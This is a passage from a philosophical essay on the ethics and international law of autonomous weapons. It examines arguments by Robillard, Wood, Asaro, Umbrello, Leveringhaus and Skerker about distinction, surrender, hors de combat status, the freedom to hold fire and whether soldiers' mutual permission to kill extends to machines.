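The weapons must therefore expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. Both conditions are stricter than premise 3. A robot as dangerous to civilians as the soldiers it replaced would fail the first, and one that was safer than soldiers but not as safe as engineers could make it would fail the second.

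### Who does the killing

*What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) gives the most direct defence of the missing assumption, that it does not matter whether a person or a machine singles out the victim. Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. If it is, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights, in which case sending it to war could wrong it. If it is not, the people who designed and launched it are responsible, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm would follow and could have acted otherwise. Any harm for which nobody is responsible is an accident, as when a shell malfunctions in a way nobody could foresee. He thinks Sparrow's worry depends on a machine that makes real decisions but is not responsible for them, an idea he considers incoherent.

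In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He describes a machine that is not an agent as a social institution in physical form. He argues that a procedure for choosing targets would have the same moral standing whether software or a building full of office workers carried it out.

If Robillard is right, the commander already has the law's permission to kill and is using it through a machine, so the argument does not have to extend that permission to the machine. Heller takes the same view and points out that commanders have long attacked people and objects that they had not individually chosen. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter has dropped it. Artillery crews fire into areas where they only suspect that there are enemy soldiers, and the crew of a B-52 at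 25,000 feet cannot identify the individual people below. If killing by machine is wrong because no human being considered the victim as an individual, these methods are wrong too.

Some critics accept this account of the machine but still object to the weapon. Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, agrees that such weapons carry out their programmers' targeting decisions, but Heller reports that he would oppose even one that complied perfectly with the law. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, concedes that the charge that these weapons are evil in themselves is strongest if the robot is considered the killer. If people are the killers, whether the weapon shows disrespect for its victims depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks that is still enough to justify a ban. Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change and that people no longer find artillery more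 disrespectful than killing face to face. They expect robots to become ordinary in the same way, though they admit that nobody can know this. The prediction may well be right, but people have got used to some terrible things, so their getting used to robots would not show that the weapons are acceptable.

Heller also thinks that critics who compare people with machines imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and does what he intends. Decades of psychological research suggest that soldiers in combat are not like this, and Heller believes machines will eventually follow the law better than they do. He is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers. But McMahan and Haque cite many of the same failings to explain why the law should be less demanding of soldiers than morality is. A standard that allows for human weakness is easier for a machine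 to meet, so meeting it is a weaker reason to use the machine. Eggert defends the gap between law and morality for human soldiers but rejects the legal baseline for machines, because they do not have the difficulties that justify it.

### Wood on distinction

Arkin and Heller both ask whether a machine can comply with the law. Wood, who leads a research group on military technology at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the question is badly posed. The principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell lawful targets from protected people, mainly governs attacks, not weapons. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and Wood argues that only agents can act. After launch, an autonomous weapon "executes processes", just as a shell follows the path its gunners set. The attacker is the person who launched the weapon, so it is that person who complies with the law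 or breaks it.

Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there among the military staff, and the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send an armed drone that recognises military clothing very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone will kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and that bombing the building would be unlawful, because the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians and the drone would do less.

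On this account, whether a machine may be used depends on what a particular commander knows about how that machine will behave in a particular place. Premise 3 is then neither necessary nor sufficient. A crude weapon that could not tell a soldier from a farmer might be lawful on a stretch of seabed with no civilians. A weapon better than any soldier at recognising uniforms could still be unlawful if its user sent it into a crowded market for a trivial gain. The comparison also changes, because the alternative to the machine may be a bomb rather than a soldier.

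Wood anticipates the objection that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone singles her out. He replies that the commander has the same target and intention in both cases, and that the bomb does not distinguish between people at all. The cleaner would have reason to prefer the drone. But Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a commander who knows about the mops knows that his weapon will sometimes shoot people whom a careful observer would have doubts about. An order to a squad to shoot anyone holding a long object would not obviously be lawful just because a bomb would have killed more people. Wood makes a strong case that the drone would reduce deaths, but a weaker one about what it means to direct an attack at someone.

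Wood's treatment of wounded soldiers has a similar difficulty. The law protects anyone whom an attacker should recognise as hors de combat, and he argues that this depends on the information the attacker can reasonably get. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the men in front of him, while a fighter pilot can't, so the infantryman has a stricter duty. Suppose the conscript by the depot is not asleep but unconscious from a blast. The scout might see the blood, while a munition overhead might detect only a motionless man in uniform. On Wood's account, the commander who launched it may have done nothing unlawful, even though he could have sent someone better able to see. The duty to choose weapons that reduce incidental harm does not help the conscript, because it protects civilians. But the law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, so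 Wood thinks an autonomous weapon must have at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight. Otherwise its users must restrict it, for example to single strikes that cannot hit the same people again once they are wounded.

For revisionists, the most important consequence of Wood's account is that a commander, rather than a scout, now relies on the uniform rule. The commander can usually judge no better than the scout whether the war is just, so McMahan's main reason for the concession still applies to him. But the commander is much less likely to be frightened or to have only a few seconds to decide, which weakens any justification based on the confusion of combat.

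### Lawful killings that are wrong

All these defences compare the machine with a soldier who keeps the law, or with some other lawful way of fighting. That might be enough for someone who thinks lawful killing in war is normally permissible. For a revisionist, who thinks many lawful killings are grave wrongs, "may" in premise 1 is ambiguous between legal and moral permission. McMahan's concession is only about what the law should permit. If "may" is legal, the argument shows only that using the machine is lawful. If it is moral, McMahan rejects the premise for soldiers without a just cause.

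A defender of the machine can reply by comparing it with a soldier. If the conscript is defending his country, an invader's loitering munition would wrong him by killing him, but so would the scout's bullet. An invader's rifles and howitzers also kill innocent defenders, and no revisionist concludes that the law should ban those weapons. Revisionists object to the invader fighting at all, whatever weapons he uses.

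This is a good reply to anyone who objects to autonomous weapons merely because they kill people who are not liable. It works best where a machine replaces artillery, since gunners rarely see the people they kill and cannot spare them individually. It is less convincing where a machine replaces infantry, because soldiers often don't take shots the law allows. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15 per cent said they had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned the figure, but few doubt that some soldiers hold back. Arkin presents this as evidence of how hard it is to train people to fight, but a revisionist may think that some of this restraint spared innocent people.

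The scout might lower his rifle when he sees that the conscript is asleep. Engineers could build a similar restraint into a munition, but the standard of following the law as well as a soldier gives them no reason to, because a soldier who spares the sleeping man follows the law no better than one who shoots him. A machine could therefore follow the law as well as soldiers do and still kill many more people who are not liable to be killed.

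The problem also arises for Simpson and Müller's conditions, although they take no side on who is liable to attack. They use the ordinary line between combatants and civilians for simplicity and invite readers to substitute their own. If a revisionist does so, the soldiers of a country resisting invasion count among the people whom the weapons must put at less risk. The invader could then use robots only if they endangered the defending army less than his own troops did, and no invader would want such robots. The defenders, facing soldiers who are mostly liable, could meet the condition far more easily. The rule would therefore favour the just side, and McMahan thinks the law cannot yet adopt such a rule because both sides would claim its benefits. A revisionist who accepts autonomous weapons for now must accept them as he accepts the rest of the law, knowing that their use will do a great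 deal of wrong.

Simpson and Müller also acknowledge a problem that comparing one machine with one soldier leaves out. Revisionists hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars and so make those wars rarer, but a government that can fight with machines needs fewer people to agree. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is a related one, that wars with fewer casualties are easier for democracies to start. He answers that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. That is true, but it does not show that the effect is harmless. A government that sends infantry into an unjust war needs many thousands of people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse, and each weapon that replaces some of them makes refusal less likely to stop the war.

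## The view that status rules cannot be applied without human judgment

Defenders of autonomous weapons assume that a soldier can apply the status rules using only what he can observe. This is plausible for uniforms, which are easy to see. But a soldier may attack someone in enemy uniform only if no protection applies, and some people without uniforms are also lawful targets. Critics think that most of the law's difficulty lies in these qualifications, and that applying them takes a kind of judgment that machines lack.

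### What the law adds to the uniform

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects soldiers who are hors de combat. It covers those who surrender, are incapacitated or, as the ICRC summarises it, are in the enemy's power, and a soldier loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Raised hands and some wounds are easy to see. But a man lying still in a ditch may be unconscious, asleep or waiting to shoot, and the law protects him only if he is unconscious. Whether he is in the enemy's power depends on where the enemy is and what it can do to him, which a picture of the man alone will not show.

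Article 24 of the First Geneva Convention protects medics and chaplains, who may wear the same uniform as everyone else. Under Article 18 of the Protocol, each side must try to make such people identifiable, usually with a red cross or red crescent on a white ground. A camera can detect the emblem if the armlet is clean and turned the right way, but a medic who has lost his armlet is still protected. Carrying a gun doesn't show that someone is a combatant either. Article 13 of the Protocol lets the staff of a civilian medical unit carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and the First Convention makes a similar allowance for military medical units, so an observer would have to recognise what the gun is for.

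With civilians, an observer must recognise direct participation in hostilities under Article 51(3), for which 2009 ICRC guidance sets three tests. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side at the other's expense. A farmer who shoots at soldiers looting his house fails the last test, because the guidance excludes defence against unlawful violence. Through a sensor, he might look exactly like a villager ambushing a patrol. In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, Maya Brehm argues that a detected firearm would not make someone a valid target, even combined with data about his clothes, gestures, height and location.

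The villager is a target only while he prepares his attack, carries it out and gets away, so an observer also needs to know what he was doing an hour ago and whether he has finished. Some governments hold that a civilian who fights repeatedly stays a target between attacks. Some lawyers reject this, and whoever programs the machine would have to choose between the two views.

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt. Whether there is doubt depends on the quality of the observer's evidence, not on anything visible in the person. Software might assign a 90 per cent probability that a man is a fighter, but the Protocol does not specify whether the remaining 10 per cent counts as doubt. Someone has to decide how many mistakes to accept, and might reasonably decide differently for an empty ridge and a market street.

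Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm to civilians would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, and none of this can be determined from the target's appearance. The duty to cancel is especially awkward for an autonomous weapon because the commander who launched it may no longer be in contact with it.

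### A soldier who drops his rifle

Suppose a drone with no operator is hunting infantry along a tree line. A soldier in enemy uniform steps out, looks up, drops his rifle and walks towards the drone with his arms at his sides. Under the uniform rule he is a target unless he has surrendered.

Soldiers usually surrender by dropping their weapons and raising their hands, though according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, a soldier surprised by the enemy may raise his hands while still carrying a weapon. In a case about the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the European Court of Human Rights concluded that a person must at the very least raise his hands. A man who has dropped his weapon but not raised his hands does not meet this standard, and a program that applied it strictly would fire on him. A white flag would not settle whether he is surrendering, because some armies treat it as a sign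 of surrender and others as a request to negotiate. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) collects these sources and adds some awkward cases.

But walking towards the drone may itself be a signal of surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, the subject of Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), invites Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. Jasutis and colleagues describe drones carrying loudspeakers over Russian positions and soldiers calling a hotline to arrange their surrender. If the man has heard such a message, he may think the drone has come to lead him out. Or he may be walking towards the people who launched it, with a grenade in his coat. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters pretended to surrender so that they could blow themselves up among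 Iraqi troops.

One of the test cases in the same study shows that the same movement can have opposite legal consequences depending on context. Forty soldiers lay down their weapons 200 metres from an opposing trench and start walking towards it, and at 50 metres twenty of them begin to run. They may be attacking, or they may be fleeing fire from their own side. Jasutis and colleagues say that it matters whether anyone had told them to walk slowly. They conclude that the runners are targets if the running marks a resumption of hostilities, but that the other twenty are not if they clearly mean to surrender.

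The presumption in Article 50 does not apply to the man by the tree line, because nobody doubts that he is a soldier. Article 41 contains no similar presumption that a soldier is surrendering. It protects the man if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that he intends to surrender, so the machine's designers would have to decide what a reasonable observer would conclude about his intention.

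The drone also can't take him prisoner. Under the US military manual, surrender protects a soldier only if it is feasible for the other side to accept it, meaning that taking him into custody is practical and safe. Jasutis and colleagues argue that Article 41 contains no such condition and protects him from the moment he clearly expresses his intention to surrender. Their reading is closer to the text. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew of an Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them both.

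A careful drone operator would probably circle and wait to see whether the man raised his hands. Engineers could program a machine to do the same, or simply never to fire at someone who has dropped his weapon. That would work until enemy soldiers learned to drop their rifles whenever they heard a drone and pick them up when it had gone. The designers would then need another rule for people who were only stalling. An army might still accept being fooled now and then, since it has less to lose by waiting when no soldier is in danger, but the machine's programmers would have made that choice long before anyone met this man.

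Soldiers already surrender in operations that use robots, but people control the robots. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that an operation with ground robots and explosive-laden armoured vehicles led to the capture of more than 250 Russian soldiers. The robots were remote-controlled, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026).

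### Asaro on rules written for people

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, thinks such cases show that distinction requires interpretation, and that a procedure for sorting people into civilians and combatants is not enough to apply it. He points out that the ICRC published its tests for direct participation as guidance, to help a moral agent through several layers of interpretation. A computer can apply the rules of chess without asking what they are for, but a soldier applying the law of war has to ask what an act means in a particular village on a particular day. Asaro thinks the drafters took for granted that human beings would do this, and relied on combatants' compassion and judgment to settle what the text leaves open.

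Asaro also argues that a machine would fail to do what the law demands even if it classified everyone correctly. The law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake, and calculating the right answer does not fulfill that duty. Similarly, he argues, a state should not let a program convict people, however accurate it is, because due process includes a defendant's right to question a rule and its application to them before someone who can understand the objection. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise soldiers and leave the decision to them.

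In 2012, Asaro thought that no known computer system could weigh conflicting legal interpretations. That is no longer safe to assume, now that language models can set out both sides of a legal dispute. His argument about the duty to consider does not depend on what computers can do, but the comparison with a court supports it less well than he suggests. A defendant gets a hearing, whereas the scout may lawfully shoot the sleeping conscript without considering anything except whether he is an enemy soldier. If the law required considered judgment about each life, much ordinary soldiering would be unlawful too.

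His point about interpretation is stronger, but it does not show who has to interpret the law, or when. Lawyers and officers interpret it before a battle and write rules of engagement, which soldiers then apply with much less thought. A machine's settings could embody an interpretation in the same way. But there are some cases that nobody foresaw, like that of the man with no rifle and his arms at his sides.

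### Soldiers who are powerless against a machine

Nathan Wood, who defends the use of imperfect drones, and the philosopher Steven Umbrello argue that the law protects many more soldiers from machines than armies suppose. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* starts from the part of Article 41 that protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". In its main example, a Coalition tank brigade in the First Gulf War meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert, far from civilians and other friendly troops. The Iraqis are healthy and have not offered to surrender, but the tank crews can see that they have no radio or anti-tank weapons, only rifles that cannot damage the tanks. Umbrello and Wood think the Iraqis are out of the fight and that the crews may not simply kill them. The crews may drive on, disarm them or take them prisoner, but if the Iraqis refuse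 an order to throw down their rifles, they become targets again.

If Coalition infantry are beside the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outgunned than before, but they can kill someone, so they are lawful targets. On this account, a soldier who cannot defend himself is still a lawful target if he has the power to harm his enemy. The same test applies when a fully autonomous Reaper drone, flying to attack an insurgent leader, passes over a heavily armed company isolated in the hills. The company cannot harm the drone and is arguably hors de combat. But if the drone is covering a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, it may attack the same company. One odd result is that an army's machines have to spare more enemy soldiers when they are better protected.

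Soldiers on a train far behind the lines are often powerless against an air attack, yet everyone agrees that an enemy may bomb the train. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to this, but reply that the existing law is not fully coherent either, because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious by a blast but not one asleep in his barracks.

Whether Umbrello and Wood's test would protect the sleeping conscript depends on which threats count. He cannot hurt a loitering munition, but the supplies in his depot help other soldiers hurt the munition's owners, and the company in the hills might come down next week. Umbrello and Wood allow in a note that people in a position to harm others may count as still in combat. If that covers harm next week, the test protects almost nobody, and if it covers only the next hour, armies would have to give up much of their bombing. States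 have not accepted such a limit. The United States attacked retreating Iraqi troops in 1991 and later defended this on the ground that a retreating force remains dangerous. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 41 protects completely defenceless soldiers who have not surrendered, but state practice is mostly against Umbrello and Wood.

Umbrello and Wood claim only that nobody can decide whether the Iraqis in the desert are hors de combat by looking at one side. That is hard to deny, and it rules out any scheme in which a machine determines legal status from the target alone. It is less clear that this makes human judgment necessary. The facts that decide the tank case are the range of a rifle, the thickness of armour and the position of friendly troops, and a computer may keep track of these better than a tired lieutenant. Umbrello and Wood leave the final decision to commanders partly because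 of current technical obstacles.

Revisionists also have a reason to favor this reading. Shooting a platoon that cannot harm anyone does not prevent any unjust killing, whichever side is in the right, so on McMahan's account the soldiers would not be liable to be killed. Adopting this test would bring the law a little closer to deep morality without requiring anyone to know whose cause is just.

### Whether better classification would be enough

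Participants in this debate often conflate two objections. The first is that classifying people correctly takes human judgment. The second is that a person must remain free not to fire even at someone who is certainly a lawful target. A perfect classifier would fully answer the first objection but would not address the second, because it would still mark a sleeping conscript as a target.

The simplest reply to the worry about classification is to use the machine only where hard cases are rare. An army could confine it to the open sea or to ground that civilians have left, and give it minutes instead of days to find a target. Brehm objects in her paper for Article 36 that this can gradually shift the burden of proof. Once an army has declared a danger zone, people inside it may have to show that they are not targets, although Article 50 puts the burden on the attacker. This danger is real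 on land but much smaller on the seabed. Closing off an area also does not protect soldiers who surrender or are wounded, since that can happen wherever there are soldiers. A time limit helps them more, because less can change after the commander last saw the area.

Someone could instead make the judgment in advance. Wood places the duty to distinguish on the commander who launches the weapon, and Umbrello and Wood describe how much work that would involve. While an army is fighting its way into a city, they think the army may treat all enemy fighters as in combat unless they are badly hurt or trying to surrender, partly because the fighters can still harm civilians. Once the army holds the city, many of the same people are in its power. Districts may change hands daily, so commanders would have to be able to change the weapon's targeting rules as quickly. A commander can adjust the rules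 for a district but can't know that a particular man there will drop his rifle three hours later, and so can only set a rule for such cases. Brehm thinks that fixing decisions in advance this way unacceptably restricts people who have a duty to keep using their discretion.

Defenders also point out that soldiers misjudge. The Apache crew understood that the two insurgents wanted to surrender, but fired on human legal advice. Asaro replies that the allowances we make for people under stress should not become the standard for a decision to kill, and that an army can relieve much of the stress by keeping soldiers at a distance without automating the decision. This is a good reason to improve human decisions. But if the objection is only that machines will shoot the wrong people, it depends on whether they do so more often than soldiers, since a wounded man mistaken for a threat is no better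 off because a human made the mistake. Tests could in principle settle this, and the results might differ between recognizing surrender and recognizing uniforms.

### The freedom to hold fire

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. He calls the men they were aiming at "naked soldiers", although only one was naked. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not fire at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, was aiming at an Austrian who lit a cigarette, and could not bring himself to shoot a man who was just standing there. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath behind the lines, disliked the idea of killing a naked man, and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

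Walzer agrees that the rules of war permitted all these killings. The soldiers held back because for a moment they saw a fellow human being where they had expected an enemy, not because they were applying a rule. Daniel Restrepo has since built a stricter argument on such cases. Umbrello and Wood regard it with caution because it may prove too much, since soldiers call in artillery and air strikes precisely so that they can hit people who can't hit back.

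Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, objects that autonomous weapons remove the human freedom to refuse an order, which he considers distinctive of human agency. After launch, an autonomous weapon picks one man among many and kills him, and nobody can reconsider. He calls this the Argument from Human Agency. He rejects the separate claim that the machine violates the dead man's dignity, because a soldier killed by a mortar shell is just as much a victim of being in the wrong place.

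Leveringhaus considers three difficulties for the argument that autonomous weapons remove the human freedom to refuse to kill. First, if combatants have no right that enemies refrain from killing them, it is not obvious why anyone should be free to spare them. He answers that morality includes more than rights, and that pity or mercy can make it better not to kill someone you are permitted to kill. Second, existing weapons may already have removed this freedom, since a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet never sees the people below. He replies that the pilot still has to decide to release the bomb, but accepts that other weapons which leave little opportunity for second thoughts are more troubling than people usually admit. The third and most serious difficulty is that mercy is optional, so if machines greatly reduced casualties, that gain could outweigh the loss of the freedom to refuse. He concludes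 that the argument only raises the standard autonomous weapons have to meet.

The replies about places, commanders and human error also have some force here. When a machine hunts unmanned vehicles in an empty sea, there is nobody to spare. A commander might order his munitions to leave sleeping or bathing men alone, but enemies could exploit this new rule of protection, and it would not have covered the Austrian with his cigarette. Soldiers often don't use their freedom to hold fire, or use it as Graves did, without saving the bather.

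Leveringhaus assumes for convenience that combatants are morally permitted to kill each other, as Walzer believes. Revisionists reject this view, so the freedom to hold fire matters more to them. On their account, a soldier on an unjust side who spares a defender respects the defender's right to life, which is much more than showing mercy.

However, the stories do not suggest that soldiers spare the right people. Orwell held back because his target was holding up his trousers, and none of these men knew how far his target was responsible for the war. When soldiers on a just side hold back, they may spare someone who is liable to be killed and will go on to kill innocent people. The case for preserving the freedom to hold back is therefore strongest for armies that ought not to be fighting, and these are the armies least likely to accept a restriction for that reason.

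## The view that the rules are an agreement between human soldiers

Walzer thinks soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other because each has become dangerous. Some philosophers instead defend this equality by arguing that soldiers may attack each other because they, or their states, have accepted rules that allow it. On this view, it matters who the parties to the agreement are, since a soldier who has accepted that enemy soldiers may attack him has not obviously accepted that a machine may.

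### Convention and contract

In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), the philosopher George Mavrodes asks why soldiers should spare civilians. *In Response to Mavrodes' "Conventions and the Morality of War"* (Frazier, 2006) describes the first half of the essay as a critique of Elizabeth Anscombe and others who defended civilian immunity by arguing that civilians are innocent. Mavrodes replies that soldiers are not always guiltier than civilians, because a reluctant draftee may be less to blame for a war than a civilian who paid for it and cheered it on.

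He then imagines countries that settle their disputes by single combat between champions. If the practice worked, it would save so many lives that a country whose champion lost would have a strong moral reason not to send in its army. Mavrodes thinks civilian immunity is a less ambitious practice of the same kind, which limits the killing to one class of people. The duty to respect civilian immunity is real, like the duty to stop at Waldron's red light, but it holds only where others keep the practice too.

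Mavrodes's argument explains why soldiers should not attack anyone outside the chosen class, but it does not show that the people inside the class have lost their right to life. A champion may be a good man fighting for a just cause, and his opponent may still wrong him by killing him.

The philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji has tried to fill this gap. *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (Benbaji 2008) answers McMahan's charge that moral equality lets soldiers violate innocent people's right to life. Benbaji and Daniel Statman later developed this answer into a theory of the whole law of war in *War by Agreement* (2019), which treats the rules of war as a fair and mutually beneficial agreement between states. On their view, people have some rights before any agreement, including the right to life. By accepting their own society's rules, people authorise their state to make treaties for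 them, and those treaties can change their rights.

An agreement has this effect only if people actually accept its rules. It is not enough that they would accept them under ideal conditions. The rules must also leave everyone better off than if each party relied on its own strength, and they must not create unfair or disrespectful relationships. Benbaji and Statman think the law of war meets these conditions. They argue that decent states want armies that obey, because an army whose soldiers first had to satisfy themselves that a war was just would be worse at deterring and repelling attacks. So states allow each other's soldiers to fight without holding them responsible for the war itself. States also protect all civilians, including some who would otherwise be liable to attack, because a general ban on attacking civilians reduces the killing.

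On this theory, a scout from an invading army does not wrong the sleeping conscript by shooting him. The conscript's state accepted the rules on his behalf, and he gained from them because they give soldiers on his own side the same permission. He could fairly object that he never agreed to the rules himself.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Benbaji and Statman's *War by Agreement* doubts that accepting the rules, in the book's sense, is enough to give up a right to life. Benbaji and Statman take their notion of acceptance from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, for whom people can accept a rule out of habit, self-interest or a wish to do as others do, even if they think it morally objectionable. Chinese citizens, for example, may accept that Xi Jinping is their president without endorsing him. If acceptance requires a fair political system, the agreement excludes authoritarian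 states and covers only a few countries. If a leader's signature instead counts whenever decent citizens would have signed for themselves, his decision makes no difference, because his country is bound whether he signs or not. The reviewer concludes that it is then unclear in what sense this is still a contract.

The objection seems right. A defender of the agreement view would naturally say instead that the rules bind because they are good rules, whoever signed them. But McMahan already says something close to this about the law, and he does not think it makes killing just combatants permissible.

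### What soldiers give up, and to whom

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Skerker, a philosopher who has spent his career working with the US military, and his colleagues Purves and Jenkins argue against autonomous weapons on similar grounds. They look for an objection that would hold even if the weapons achieved a just cause with fewer deaths among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops. They observe that many people find killing by robot grotesque, but that critics have struggled to say how it differs from killing by long-range missile.

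Their account begins with the police. Everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights, and we can usually do so only by supporting institutions. This support includes paying taxes, obeying rules and giving up certain claims against the people who work in those institutions. Because we have given up a claim against arrest, an officer who follows due process can arrest a suspect without wronging him. The duty also applies abroad, which is why a tourist must obey the local police. In war, a soldier owes the same kind of support to the enemy's institutions, whose soldiers are protecting their own people. Soldiers on each side therefore give up their claims against being attacked by the other.

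A soldier gives up his claim not to be killed only against enemy combatants who keep the rules, so they still wrong him if they kill him wantonly or cause needless suffering. He does not waive his right to life, which would let anybody kill him. Skerker and colleagues argue that he need not say anything to give up this claim, because by enlisting he takes on a role in an adversarial system, together with its norms. The arrangement has to favour neither side because no international body can say with authority whose war is just. McMahan concludes from this that the law should be neutral, whereas Skerker and colleagues conclude that each side has a moral permission to kill.

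The argument does not cover the conscript in the depot, because Skerker and colleagues deal only with volunteers and leave aside the more complex case for conscripts. It also applies only to the armies of "basically just" states, which largely respect their inhabitants' basic rights and enforce the law fairly, though they need not be democracies. Suppose, then, that the sleeping man enlisted by choice and that both countries meet this standard.

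When a soldier gives up his claim, his enemies gain a permission, which they may choose whether to use. Skerker and colleagues argue that only someone who can have duties can hold such a permission. Such a person can act intentionally, respond to reasons, see when her duties require restraint, and judge when it would be wrong to insist on her rights. Their example is a landlord who understands that she may not build on a neighbour's property and who delays evicting a tenant who has fallen behind on rent because of serious illness.

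Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine could not qualify even if its outward behaviour were flawless. An engineer might program it with moral rules, but it would not understand that they differ in kind from the rules of a game. To appreciate what a life is worth, a person must first know what her own is worth to her, which she learns by choosing projects, failing at some and knowing that she will die. They doubt that a machine could feel anything, and rank it below a sociopath in this respect, since he at least values his own life.

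The officer who launches the machine has permission to kill, but Skerker and colleagues deny that he can pass it on. They compare him with a tax accountant, whose client gives up some privacy so that she can examine his papers, but who may not send those papers to another firm. Nor can an executive hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, they argue, an officer may kill the enemy himself but may not delegate the killing to a machine, because the enemy never gave up his claim not to be killed by a machine, and never could.

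Skerker and colleagues conclude that "all AWS targets are illegitimate targets," even when the autonomous weapons system (AWS) obeys the law perfectly. A volunteer wounded by an enemy rifleman has no reason to resent the rifleman, because both accepted the same terms. But if a machine wounds him, he may resent the officer who sent it, even if it checked his uniform carefully. Skerker and colleagues do not say whether this wrong outweighs the lives that such machines might save.

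### A mere tool or a moral agent

An accountant may run her client's figures through a computer program without breaking confidentiality. The client objects to the second firm because other people will read her papers. The comparison therefore works only if an autonomous weapon is more like the second firm than the program.

A journal referee put this problem to Skerker and colleagues as a dilemma. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a means by which a person kills, and nobody has outsourced anything. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and enemy soldiers could give up their claims against it as they do against each other. On this argument, the agreement between soldiers does not rule out using the weapon in either case.

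Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons and reply only about sophisticated ones. They distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead soldiers to break the rules:

- An empirical mistake is an error about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun.
- A practical mistake is a failure to act on a correct judgment, such as reacting a moment too late or missing through fatigue and hitting a bystander.
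- A moral mistake is an error in weighing the considerations, made even with all the facts.

A machine with better sensors and faster reactions might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than a soldier. It could then match the soldier's overall record without any capacity for moral judgment. So its good conduct would not prove that it was a moral agent, and Skerker and colleagues conclude that sending it could still count as outsourcing.

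This defeats the claim that a machine must be a moral agent to keep the rules. It does less to show that the machine is more than a tool. People want good tools to avoid empirical and practical mistakes, and a guided missile that misses less often is still a missile. Skerker and colleagues say that an autonomous weapon "targets combatants for harm on its own", whereas a gun does not. But a landmine also strikes a person whom nobody picked out, and Skerker and colleagues offer no clear way to tell when a device stops being a means and becomes something to which an officer has handed the task.

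Their concession about simple weapons is also larger than it looks. The loitering munition over the depot cannot weigh considerations or adhere to the rules in their sense, so the agreement gives the sleeping volunteer no special complaint against it. If engineers improved it until it recognised surrender and wounds better than any soldier could, he would gain such a complaint. He may have other complaints against the crude version, above all that it might kill him after he has surrendered. If he had to face one of the two, he would surely choose the improved version.

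Robillard thinks a machine only carries out its designers' conditional orders. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers stand in a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise an enemy could attack an elderly engineer for an aircraft she worked on thirty years ago. That is a good reason to look to the officer instead of the engineer. But Heller and others who defend these weapons readily accept this, because the officer is a human being with duties, to whom the soldier did give up his claim.

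The requirement that the killer be able to bear duties also has strange results outside the case of autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues say that an army would wrong enemy soldiers by attacking them with trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths. But using child soldiers seems to wrong mostly the children. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, and it is hard to believe that the crews had a grievance they would not have had against a man with an anti-tank gun. Any large army probably contains a few sociopaths as well. On this account, they violate the rights of the people they kill even when they obey every rule, while other soldiers who obey the same rules do not, although nobody on either side could detect the difference.

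The terms of the agreement are also a difficulty, because Skerker and colleagues derive most of them from what benefits soldiers. The rule of necessity, for instance, lets soldiers attack when they must to take an objective and spares them gratuitous violence. A soldier choosing rules on that basis before a war might well accept machines that were better than people at sparing the wounded. The exclusion of machines comes from a claim about who can hold a permission, not from the soldier's interests.

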